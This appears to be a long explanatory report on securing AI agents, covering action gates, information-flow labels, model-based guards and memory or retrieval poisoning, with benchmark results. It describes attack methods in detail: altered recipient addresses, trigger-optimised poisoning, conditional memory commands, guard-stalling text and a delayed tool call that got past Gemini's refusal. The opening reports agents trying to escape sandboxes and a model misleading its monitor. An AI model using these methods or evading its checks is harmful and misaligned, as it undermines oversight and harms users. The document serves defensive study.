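| OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |

The companies ran these tests themselves, on incidents they already knew about, and OpenAI calls its results preliminary. Anthropic's review of reasoning failed to flag Mythos 5 because the model's explanation led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Newer models behave better, but not reliably. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

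The weaknesses in the environment apply more directly to companies' own deployments, since many give agents a package server, a shared credential or network settings that nobody has tested. An attacker who manipulates a capable agent through prompt injection could use the same routes out of isolation, although the agent's safeguards might still stop the attack.

An agent may also try to get around its isolation during ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to break through Artifactory to get them, but failed. The invoice agent could face a similar obstacle when its sandbox refuses the connection to the exchange-rate service.

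## Can a check on each action stop misuse of legitimate tools?

Suppose the developer asks the invoice agent to email a sample invoice to a customer's accounts department, using the address on the customer's website. An attacker has changed that address, so the agent sends the invoice to the attacker. The email tool is genuine and unchanged, so verification finds nothing wrong. The sandbox doesn't help either, because the harness runs the email tool outside it and the agent has permission to send email. The attacker doesn't need to put an instruction on the page. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, in which a false value does harm once a sensitive operation uses it.

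An action gate sits between the model and its tools. For each call the model proposes, the gate receives the tool's name and arguments, such as a recipient and a message, and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue for checking tool calls because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them and because, unlike the model's reasoning, they have a fixed structure that a program can inspect. But the gate can't stop the agent from giving the user a false answer, because a written answer isn't a tool call.

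Some gates apply fixed rules, while others ask a second language model to judge each action.

### Rules for each tool

Progent gives each tool its own rules. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into rules. One rule might allow the email tool only if the attachment is the sample invoice.
2. The gate compares each proposed call with the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid something. If no rule allows the call, the gate refuses it and returns an error message, so that the agent can try something else.
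3. After a tool returns a result, the language model may propose new rules that take the result into account.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't.

A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. A policy that allows any new call needs approval, so hostile text may affect the rules that the model writes, but it can't give the agent new permissions without approval. This answers a criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent's updates to relax its rules.

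But the guarantee may not protect the invoice. If the first policy lets the agent email anyone, the model may read the altered page and propose restricting the email tool to the attacker's address. This change narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically. If the first policy allows no email until the agent has found an address, the user must approve adding the address, and a user who hasn't checked it may well do so.

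Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that the agent remained about as useful. The rules from the first step alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. In the main test, the system automatically approved every wider policy to simulate a careless user. The low rate therefore shows how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, but provides little evidence about the guarantee. Only 6% of updates would have needed approval, so a person could realistically review them.

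### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as one that fetches a page, extracts an address and sends an invoice. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the address. An interpreter runs the program and stores the address in a variable, along with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

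The planning model never reads the text on the page, so that text can't add a step to the program, but it can still change the address. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this weakness against CaMeL in a smart-home test. The owner asked the agent to let his daughter into the house and said her ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access.

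*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, gives an altered recipient address as an example of an attack that CaMeL blocks. Both accounts can be right, because the outcome depends on the policy. Ji and colleagues describe CaMeL's two models but mention no policy on where the ID may come from. A policy that rejected IDs found in messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the owner's request, since the daughter's real ID was in a message too.

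### Trust labels and the altered address

A trust label is a mark that the harness keeps on a piece of data to record whether any of it came from an untrusted source. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use such labels in Fides, a system they developed at Microsoft. The central rule is that an output takes the least trusted label among its inputs:

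label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

With two labels, trusted and untrusted, ⊔ gives "untrusted" if either side is untrusted, and "trusted" otherwise. The rule applies to language models as well as ordinary programs. It is deliberately cautious because it is hard to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer.

Suppose the email tool's policy requires a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient, but allows untrusted text in the message. The altered page could then affect the text, but it could not trigger the email or choose who receives it.

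| Step | Inputs | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer makes the request | None | Trusted |
| The agent decides to send an email | Request | Trusted |
| The agent fetches the customer's page | Outside website | Untrusted |
| A second model extracts the address | Request and page | Untrusted |
| The agent loads the sample invoice | The company's own files | Trusted |
| The agent proposes the email | Trusted decision, untrusted recipient, trusted attachment | The gate refuses the call |

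The gate would refuse the email even if nobody had tampered with the page, because the label records where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The developer could make the address trusted by checking and confirming it. If the developer had typed the address, the email would go through, even if the message included a summary of the customer's website.

If a simpler agent's harness puts the whole page in the prompt, everything the model produces afterwards is untrusted, and the gate will refuse even an email to the address the developer typed. Fides avoids this by using a variable to store any result that is less trusted than the prompt. The planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool, or it can have a second model read the contents.

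Fides can also let a small amount of untrusted information through. The planning model can ask the second model a yes-or-no question about the page, and a policy can accept the answer because the page then controls only one bit. A wrong answer can still cause harm, for example if the question is whether a customer has paid.

A separate label covers secrecy by listing who may read a piece of data. An output may go only to people on every input's list. Suppose the accounts team and the customer may both read the invoice, but only the accounts team may read an internal price list. An email that draws on both can't go to the customer. This prevents direct leaks, though Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from it.

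Labels are only as accurate as the harness's information about its sources. Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so an instruction in a poisoned description would carry a trusted label. Labels also have to stay attached when the agent saves data to memory or sends messages to other agents.

Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies. Practical attacks succeeded once the policy checks were off, so the variables alone aren't a defence. With policies enforced, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. With the checks off, its other mechanisms reduced task completion by 6.3%.

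### Mandatory access control

Operating systems have long used mandatory access control, in which a central policy sets what each program may do and the programs can't change it. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent applies this to AI agents. It labels whole tools, agents and databases instead of individual pieces of data. A tool's labels record whether it reaches outside the machine, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive its operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private.

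SEAgent keeps a graph of the information that passes between tools and agents, and searches it for forbidden paths before each call. One policy forbids any path from a tool that fetches unchecked outside content to a tool that makes a sensitive change. If the email tool counts as sensitive, this policy blocks the email to the altered address. But it would also block an email to an address the developer had typed, because the path from the website to the email tool is the same. SEAgent allows calls that no policy covers, whereas Progent blocks them.

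None of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against SEAgent, compared with 39% against an agent without a defence. Ji and colleagues used another benchmark, API-Bank, to test whether SEAgent interferes with legitimate tasks. Its tool calls were about as accurate as an undefended agent's, and it wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before it tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so malicious text there could then influence the actions that the policy is meant to protect.

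The low number of false alarms may not carry over to AgentDojo, because some of its tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, require the agent to act on what it has read.

### Gates that ask a second model

A model-based guard receives the user's request, the conversation so far and the proposed call. It writes an analysis, then decides whether to allow or block the call. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Codex and Claude Code both use such guards to approve actions automatically.

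A guard can handle cases that no rule covers. It might detect that the address on the altered page doesn't match the customer's domain, or that the customer's earlier invoices went somewhere else. It could also approve an ordinary email that a label would block. But the guard also reads the altered page, and an attacker can write that page to mislead it. Anthropic's review of the Mythos 5 incident showed that even text that isn't hostile can mislead a monitor.

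A filter is a model that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it. It isn't an action gate, but it has the same weakness because it also has to recognise an attack from its wording. Most of the evidence about attackers who adapt to a defence concerns filters.

### Attackers who adapt

Many developers have tested their defences against a fixed collection of hostile texts, but a real attacker can rewrite a text that fails and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2026), gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and ample resources. *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), summarises the results: the attackers beat most defences based on prompts or filters in more than 90% of cases. Some of the attackers had help from human experts. Nasr and colleagues didn't test any system that restricts the agent's actions, so their results don't show whether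 CaMeL or Progent would have withstood these attacks.

Ma and colleagues included such systems. Their attacker is weaker and perhaps more typical. It doesn't know which defence is in place, gets six attempts to improve each text and learns only how often each version succeeded. They tested ten defences with five models on three of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. The table gives results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, one of the newer models. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a language model to check whether each action fits the plan, so it is partly a model-based guard.

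| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but with the older GPT-4o-mini, 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. CaMeL's attack success rate barely changed between fixed and adaptive attacks with any model, because rewording a text doesn't change where a value came from. The adaptive rate can be lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required every adaptive text to be new, while a real attacker could use whichever text worked better. The evaluation used only 57 ordinary tasks and ran each test once, so differences of a few percentage points mean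 little.

In this test, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by between 25 and 51 percentage points, depending on the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, by contrast, refers to "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That may happen with the strongest models, which Ma and colleagues didn't test with CaMeL. But among the five models they did test, the one that completed the most tasks without a defence also had the largest drop with CaMeL.

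Task completion falls even further on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 6.7%. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL because it would have needed extensive new policies. The AgentDyn paper reports that CaMeL completed no tasks and let through no attacks with any model.

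Security doesn't always reduce task completion this much. Ma and colleagues' own defence, ROPE, blocks a call only when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43.3% of tasks and let through 2.9% of adaptive attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it stopped nearly all attacks but reduced completed tasks from 36.7% to 25.0%. Nobody outside the group has confirmed these results yet.

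Attacks also succeed more often when the user lets the material the agent reads settle more of the task. With GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where the agent had to find a detail such as the amount or recipient, and 54.2% where the user had left the choice of action open. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The attacker's text looked like an ordinary part of the bill but named a different account to pay, so PIGuard found no instruction to remove and the agent paid the attacker. Progent and DRIFT stopped most attacks on open-ended requests, but with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5 of 24 adaptive attacks on these requests got past Progent.

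### Attacks that stall the guard

An attacker can also make a guard useless without changing its verdict. The agent has to wait for the guard before each action, so anything that prolongs the guard's analysis delays the agent. In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed across eight models that hostile text in a web page or file could make guards produce 13 to 63 times as much text as normal. Six older methods of slowing language models had almost no effect on guards.

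They then tried the attack in four complete agent systems. Peak delays grew 18-fold for an agent operating a desktop, 36-fold for a coding agent, 131-fold for a web agent and 148-fold for a group of agents working together. When several agents shared a guard, one poisoned document could occupy the guard and delay every agent.

An attacker can still exploit a time limit on the guard, because the gate must either allow or refuse the action when time runs out. Allowing it lets the attacker past the guard, and refusing it lets the attacker stop the agent from working. Zhou and colleagues also found that filters missed the hostile text and that more capable guards could take even longer.

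Fixed rules are much less exposed. SEAgent's policy checks don't need a model to interpret the page, and they took about 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. Progent may be more vulnerable because it uses a language model to read tool results and update its rules.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

The best argument for fixed rules is that an attacker can't reword a text to get past them. Once the address on the altered page is labelled "untrusted", nothing else on the page can change that label. But this guarantee covers only what the rules describe, and somebody has to write them. CaMeL needs policies for each set of tools, and SEAgent needs labels for every tool, which Ji and colleagues got from a language model and then checked by hand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticises Progent for the same reason, since its hand-written policies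 are easy to get wrong.

Supporters of model-based guards can reasonably argue that few companies would accept an agent that completes 39% of its tasks when it could complete 90%, and a company that switches off an overly strict gate gets no guarantee from it. A model-based guard can also account for circumstances that a rule's author didn't foresee. But the information it needs to tell a good action from a bad one often comes from a source the attacker controls.

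Progent partly avoids this problem by having its model make some decisions from trusted material alone. The model writes the first rules from the user's request. Later, before it sees a tool's result, it decides whether the rules need an update. The first rules stopped most attacks in Shi and colleagues' test. This approach works well when the request makes clear what the agent should do.

A check on each action works badly for a request such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list at this address", which is similar to one of AgentDojo's tasks, because the request doesn't specify which actions are legitimate. On many tasks of this kind, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information, which kept the agent safe but left the to-do list undone. A model-based guard would have to judge from the list itself whether each item is legitimate. The user could instead set the check to trust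 the list, which is reasonable if nobody else can edit it.

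## How does poisoned memory or retrieved text change later behaviour?

In the previous section's example, an attacker who alters a customer's address on a web page has to leave the change in place until the agent reads the page. If the agent then saves the address in its long-term memory, the attacker can restore the page the same day, and the agent will still use the wrong address when it sends next month's invoice. A developer who checks the website at that point will find nothing wrong.

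An attacker can poison an agent's retrieval store or its long-term memory. Other people write the documents in a retrieval store, such as a company's engineering handbook, so the attacker needs a way to add or edit one. The agent writes its own long-term memory, so the attacker only has to get it to read and save the attacker's text.

### Three steps to a successful attack

An attack on either target has three steps. The poisoned text has to enter the store or memory with its meaning intact. Later, the harness has to retrieve it and put it into the model's prompt. Finally, the model has to act on it. The chance that the whole attack works is therefore

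P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

An attack whose three steps succeed 90%, 50% and 20% of the time works in 9% of attempts. Researchers often report the success rate of just one or two steps as the "attack success rate", so their figures can't be compared directly.

For an outside attacker, the hardest step is often getting the poisoned text retrieved. Many systems convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetch the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the current request. So the attacker has to guess what a user will ask and write something that resembles it. Other systems load the whole memory at the start of each session, so they load the poisoned text whatever the user asks.

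### Early attacks and the access they needed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, attacked retrieval stores. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Who runs OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". Each poisoned text has one part that resembles the question, so the search finds it, and another that leads the model to the false answer. On one set of questions, adding five such texts per question to a store of about 2.7 million made the model give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker could add texts, for example by editing Wikipedia, but could not read the store, run the search or query the model.

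*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that this works only if the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones in the search results. By that reasoning, a handbook with several pages on the release procedure would be harder to poison than one with a single page.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning could cause harmful actions as well as false answers. They attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. In the store each agent searched, they planted examples that linked a trigger phrase to an action such as a sudden stop. They optimised the phrase so that any request containing it would retrieve those examples. The search returned a planted example in 82% of cases, and the whole attack worked in 63%. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 80%, which is closer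 to the retrieval figure. Poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the store. The attacker needed to be able to write to the store and know its embedding model, although the triggers often worked on other embedding models too. The user's request also had to contain the trigger phrase, which an outsider can't easily arrange.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe MINJA, an attack that doesn't require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. For example, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent follows this claim in its reasoning, and the harness saves the question together with the reasoning. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter versions of the claim,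 until the saved question looks normal but the saved reasoning still replaces patient A with patient B. When someone else asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records and copies their reasoning.

The agents stored the malicious records in 98.2% of attempts and later followed the attacker's reasoning in 76.8%. They ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The attack also depends on shared memory. The invoice agent's memory belongs to one developer, so the attacker would first have to take over that developer's account.

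### Four ways an agent writes its memory

More recent work assumes an attacker much like the man in the environment, who can only place text where the agent will read it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which such text can get into an agent's long-term memory:

1. The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what it is told.
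2. The agent's system prompt tells it to save anything relevant or important, and the model decides that the text qualifies.
3. The conversation ends or grows too long, so the harness has the model summarise it and saves the summary. This is called compaction.
4. The agent finishes a task and writes down the steps as a skill for next time.

Only the first route requires an instruction. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, and Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store that selection without further checks. A summary can also obscure who said what.

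The fourth route may be the most dangerous, because a skill directly controls what the agent does. Some agents also revise their skills after using them. If a malicious step causes no error, the agent treats it as proven and bases later steps on it.

Dash and colleagues then describe six classes of attack that use these routes. The last column below applies them to the invoice project.

| Attack | Route | Possible text or event |
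|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 1 | A readme tells the agent to remember that this project uses a certain package registry |
| Conditional command | 1 | A document tells the agent to save an exemption from security checks if the user answers "yes" |
| Repetition before compaction | 3 | A long page mentions in several places that tests are optional before deployment |
| Plausible fact | 2 | An email mentions a new address for the customer's accounts department |
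| False precedent | 2 | A log describes a successful deployment that fetched its settings from the attacker's server |
| Poisoned procedure | 4 | The agent carries out a task with a malicious step in it, then saves the steps as a skill |

Attacks in the first three classes leave signs that a filter could look for, such as the word "remember" or an unusual amount of repetition, but attacks in the last three look like ordinary information.

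### The MPBench results

Dash and colleagues tested these attacks with their benchmark, MPBench, which has 3,240 cases covering email, web browsing, scripts and other work. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a task with poisoned material, and a language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction. In the second, the user asks for something related, and the researchers check whether the agent's response follows the instruction. They ran the benchmark on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

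On average, the agent wrote the poison to memory in 50.46% of cases, including some in which it may never have used it. In 41.05% of the cases where the poison was stored, it affected the agent's behaviour in the second session. These figures are reported as the attack success rate and the retrieval success rate, though both names are a little misleading.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: followed, if stored |
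|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Poisoned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

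About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of those on Hermes worked from start to finish, so the overall averages describe neither agent well. The 5% and 43% figures come from multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results.

The model was the same, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more freely than OpenClaw and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model searches for them. Claude Code also loads its notes at the start of every conversation, so an invoice agent built on it would resemble Hermes in this respect.

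OpenClaw stored the conditional command far more often than an explicit one. Perhaps the model treated the user's "yes" as permission to save the text, although the user was answering a different question.

The benchmark simplifies real use in two ways that could affect the rates. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers put the poisoned text directly into the prompt and told the agent that the text was untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool. The second session also always concerns the subject of the poisoned entry, so the rates apply only when a later task concerns that subject.

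### Existing prompt-injection defences

Dash and colleagues tested whether four defences against prompt injection also protect memory. Many developers assume that such defences do, because prompt injection and memory poisoning enter through the same material. PIGuard and DataFilter are the filters from the previous section. CommandSans is a small model meant to remove hostile commands from text, and PromptArmor asks a large general-purpose model to look for injections.

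| Defence | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Detected, with obvious signs | Detected, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor did best but missed more than half of the attacks that looked like ordinary information. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as attacks. Dash and colleagues then adapted three of the defences to memory poisoning, which raised PIGuard's detection rate to 47.7% and CommandSans's to 61.0% but lowered PromptArmor's to 61.6%. More training may not solve the problem, because a false statement about a customer's address can have the same wording as a true one.

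Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even larger gap. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches a personal assistant through an email or calendar invitation. In one example, the attacker sends an email falsely claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address and later sends the attacker a message meant for the colleague. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, detected 85% of the texts that contained orders but only 6% of those that contained false statements or polite requests. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

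Torres and colleagues tried 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems with four models. The systems stored the poison in about 98% of cases, and it altered the agent's behaviour in about 60%. Storage was much more reliable than on OpenClaw because these systems tend to keep something from every message. ExpeL, which saves past attempts at tasks and treats them as examples to learn from, not as facts, had the lowest rates of altered behaviour, at 28% to 63% depending on the model.

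Torres and colleagues also planted a standard prompt injection from AgentDojo. The systems stored it about as often as GhostWriter's texts, but it affected later requests at most 17% of the time, largely because the search seldom retrieved it. GhostWriter's attacker rewrites each text until it closely resembles the kind of request it is meant to influence, using a public collection of emails as a guide.

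### MemoryDojo: one poisoned result over many sessions

After an agent reads a poisoned text, it does many other tasks, and each one changes its memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the poison over that time. They combined AgentDojo tasks into 155 trajectories of 3 to 60 sessions each. In every run, they added an attacker's instruction to only one tool result, usually in the first session. The instruction might ask the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. The agent read from its memory before each later session and wrote to it afterwards.

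The researchers first checked whether the memory contained the poison and how often later sessions retrieved it. They then distinguished persistence, in which a session retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves a newer entry that has picked up the poison. Finally, they counted how many later tasks the poison affected, meaning that the agent did what the attacker wanted:

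share of later tasks affected = share that retrieved the poison × share of those in which the agent obeyed it

They tested five memory systems. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 trajectories that stayed within one kind of work. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain instruction and the second is for an instruction optimised against that memory system.

| System | What it stores | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs with any later task affected |
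|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | Several layers of memory | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

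The systems differ mostly in what they retrieve after storage. Graphiti keeps the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, the whole instruction was in storage, but none of the facts returned contained it. In Memora, by contrast, a harmless fact may link to a poisoned episode and bring it into the prompt. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the poison, possibly because it has a language model extract facts from each session and discards the rest.

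The researchers optimised the instructions by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite them repeatedly, given a description of the memory system and feedback from trials in a separate simulated environment. The largest gain was for Letta. Its memory retrieved the poisoned text only slightly more often than before, but the agent obeyed the retrieved text 64% of the time, up from 24%.

An optimised instruction can also have little effect until later sessions. With Mem0, the agent obeyed the instruction during the session where it first appeared in only 10% of runs, but obeyed it during at least one later session in 40% of runs. A company that investigated only the first of these sessions would miss most of these attacks.

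Poison spread to new memory entries in all five systems. If the agent retrieves the instruction and sends an unauthorised email, the record of that session also goes into memory, where it may look like an established practice. Among sessions that retrieved poison, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one newer poisoned entry when the instructions were plain, and 37% to 63% did when they were optimised. Deleting the original entry would therefore often leave newer ones behind.

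### Fuller memories and other models

The rates were lower in conditions closer to long-term use. When the trajectories mixed banking, travel, office work and messaging, the poison affected 3% to 14% of later tasks. It sometimes affected kinds of work it wasn't written for, though much less often. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations before the same mixed tasks, the range fell to between 0% and 5%. A low rate per task can still mean many successful attacks. Memora's rate per task was 5%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

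Letta had the highest rate on the mixed tasks when its memory started empty and the lowest when it started full. Part of its memory is always in the prompt, so poison that gets in early can remain there for dozens of sessions. Poison seems less likely to get in when other information is already there. Inserting the poison halfway through a trajectory also reduced its effect on every system except Mem0, so agents may be most vulnerable when their memory is new.

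The effect also depends on the model. The researchers reused the optimised instructions with three other models, and the share of later tasks affected with Letta ranged from 5% to 46%. Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models. Its design may be safer, but the experiment compared complete systems, each with its own limit on how much it retrieves, so it doesn't isolate which part of the design helps.

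### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Dash and colleagues refer to three real-world incidents of memory poisoning, involving Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure. The Gemini case was a demonstration, not an attack on a victim. The security researcher Johann Rehberger describes it in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He set out to change Gemini's stored memories using text in a document. Gemini generally refuses to use some sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted material. Rehberger got round this by delaying the tool call, much as the conditional commands in MPBench wait for the user's reply. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) also records the case as a demonstration that planted false information.

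Rehberger had earlier made ChatGPT treat its user as 102 years old. According to Techzine, Google and other chatbot developers responded by restricting changes to long-term memory. Techzine also reports that Google had limited earlier data leaks from Gemini by changing how the chatbot displays links, but did not fix the underlying prompt injection.

The Bedrock case comes from an October 2025 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on indirect prompt injection that persists in an agent's memory. Dash and colleagues call the case an incident but mention no victims or losses, so their account doesn't establish that anyone used the attack outside research.

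The Microsoft case is more likely to involve attacks that are actually being used. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender research team published a report on "AI recommendation poisoning", which the title describes as manipulating AI memory for profit. Such attacks, like the instruction in MemoryDojo to recommend a certain hotel, make an assistant favour a particular product or company. An action gate can't stop biased recommendations or other false answers, and the user may not notice the bias because the answer looks like ordinary advice.

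## Can poisoned text be filtered out or outvoted?

A harness can check text for poison before saving it and again when a search returns it. Either check can use a filter, which judges the text by itself, or a vote, which compares it with other text on the same subject. Suppose an attacker emails the invoice agent that a customer's accounts department has a new address. A filter would have to detect that the email is an attack, while a vote would need enough other sources that give the right address.

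### Screening text before the agent saves it

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested the screen in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Each new memory goes through four stages:

1. The first stage checks length and format.
2. The second looks for passwords, access keys and personal data.
3. The third applies fixed rules for typical injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
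4. In the fourth, a language model classifies text that comes from an untrusted source, is going into shared memory or has raised a flag in the third stage.

The screen caught 83.2% of the indirect prompt injections in one collection. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks, while two existing detectors each flagged 42.8% of them. The second stage alone caught 62% of the injections, because many contained text that resembled a password. Adding the fixed rules did not raise that share.

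Karunanidhi then tried false statements on LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short conversations that repeated it. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2% of the stored text. The screen blocked none of them, and the search ranked a false memory first for every question. The share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

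In one false memory, the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number was 20. The true and false versions differ only in the number, and neither contains an instruction, so a better injection detector wouldn't help. To detect the error, the screen would already need access to the right number, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. The harness would have to check an outside source, for instance by querying Spotify or, in the invoice example, by having someone phone the customer.

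The attack was also simple, because the model wrote each text once without testing it against the screen or the search. A determined attacker could probably do more damage.

### Stricter rules for what to remember

Torres and colleagues had more success with AM-Sentry, a defence they developed against their own GhostWriter attack. It has three alternative policies for saving memories. The table shows how many of GhostWriter's false statements and polite requests each policy let into memory.

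| Policy | How it decides | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | A model judges whether the memory could be useful later | About 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Middle | A model scores the memory's origin, reliability, type and usefulness, and fixed formulas decide | 70–84% with Gemini, as low as 71% with GPT, little change with DeepSeek |
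| Strictest | A model scores seven points, fixed formulas reject some memories, and a second model checks whether the text has manipulated the first | 15% on average with these three models |

One of the middle policy's formulas helps explain why it admits so much:

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy calculates a memory's vulnerability by multiplying its type score by one minus its origin score, and rejects any memory that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction scores 1 for type, a contact detail 0.1 and a fact 0. An email from an untrusted sender scores 0.2 for origin, so an instruction in it has a vulnerability of 0.8 and is rejected. A new address in the same email scores only 0.08, and a fact scores 0 whoever sent it, so both pass this test. A second formula rejects memories that seem useless or unreliable, but an address that the model rates as essential passes even with a reliability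 score of zero.

The strictest policy checks directly whether a memory could change the agent's behaviour, which would cover a new address. But it depends on a capable model, and with the small Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77% of attacks. It would also probably admit a memory that gives the wrong number of playlists, because that number couldn't redirect a message or leak anything.

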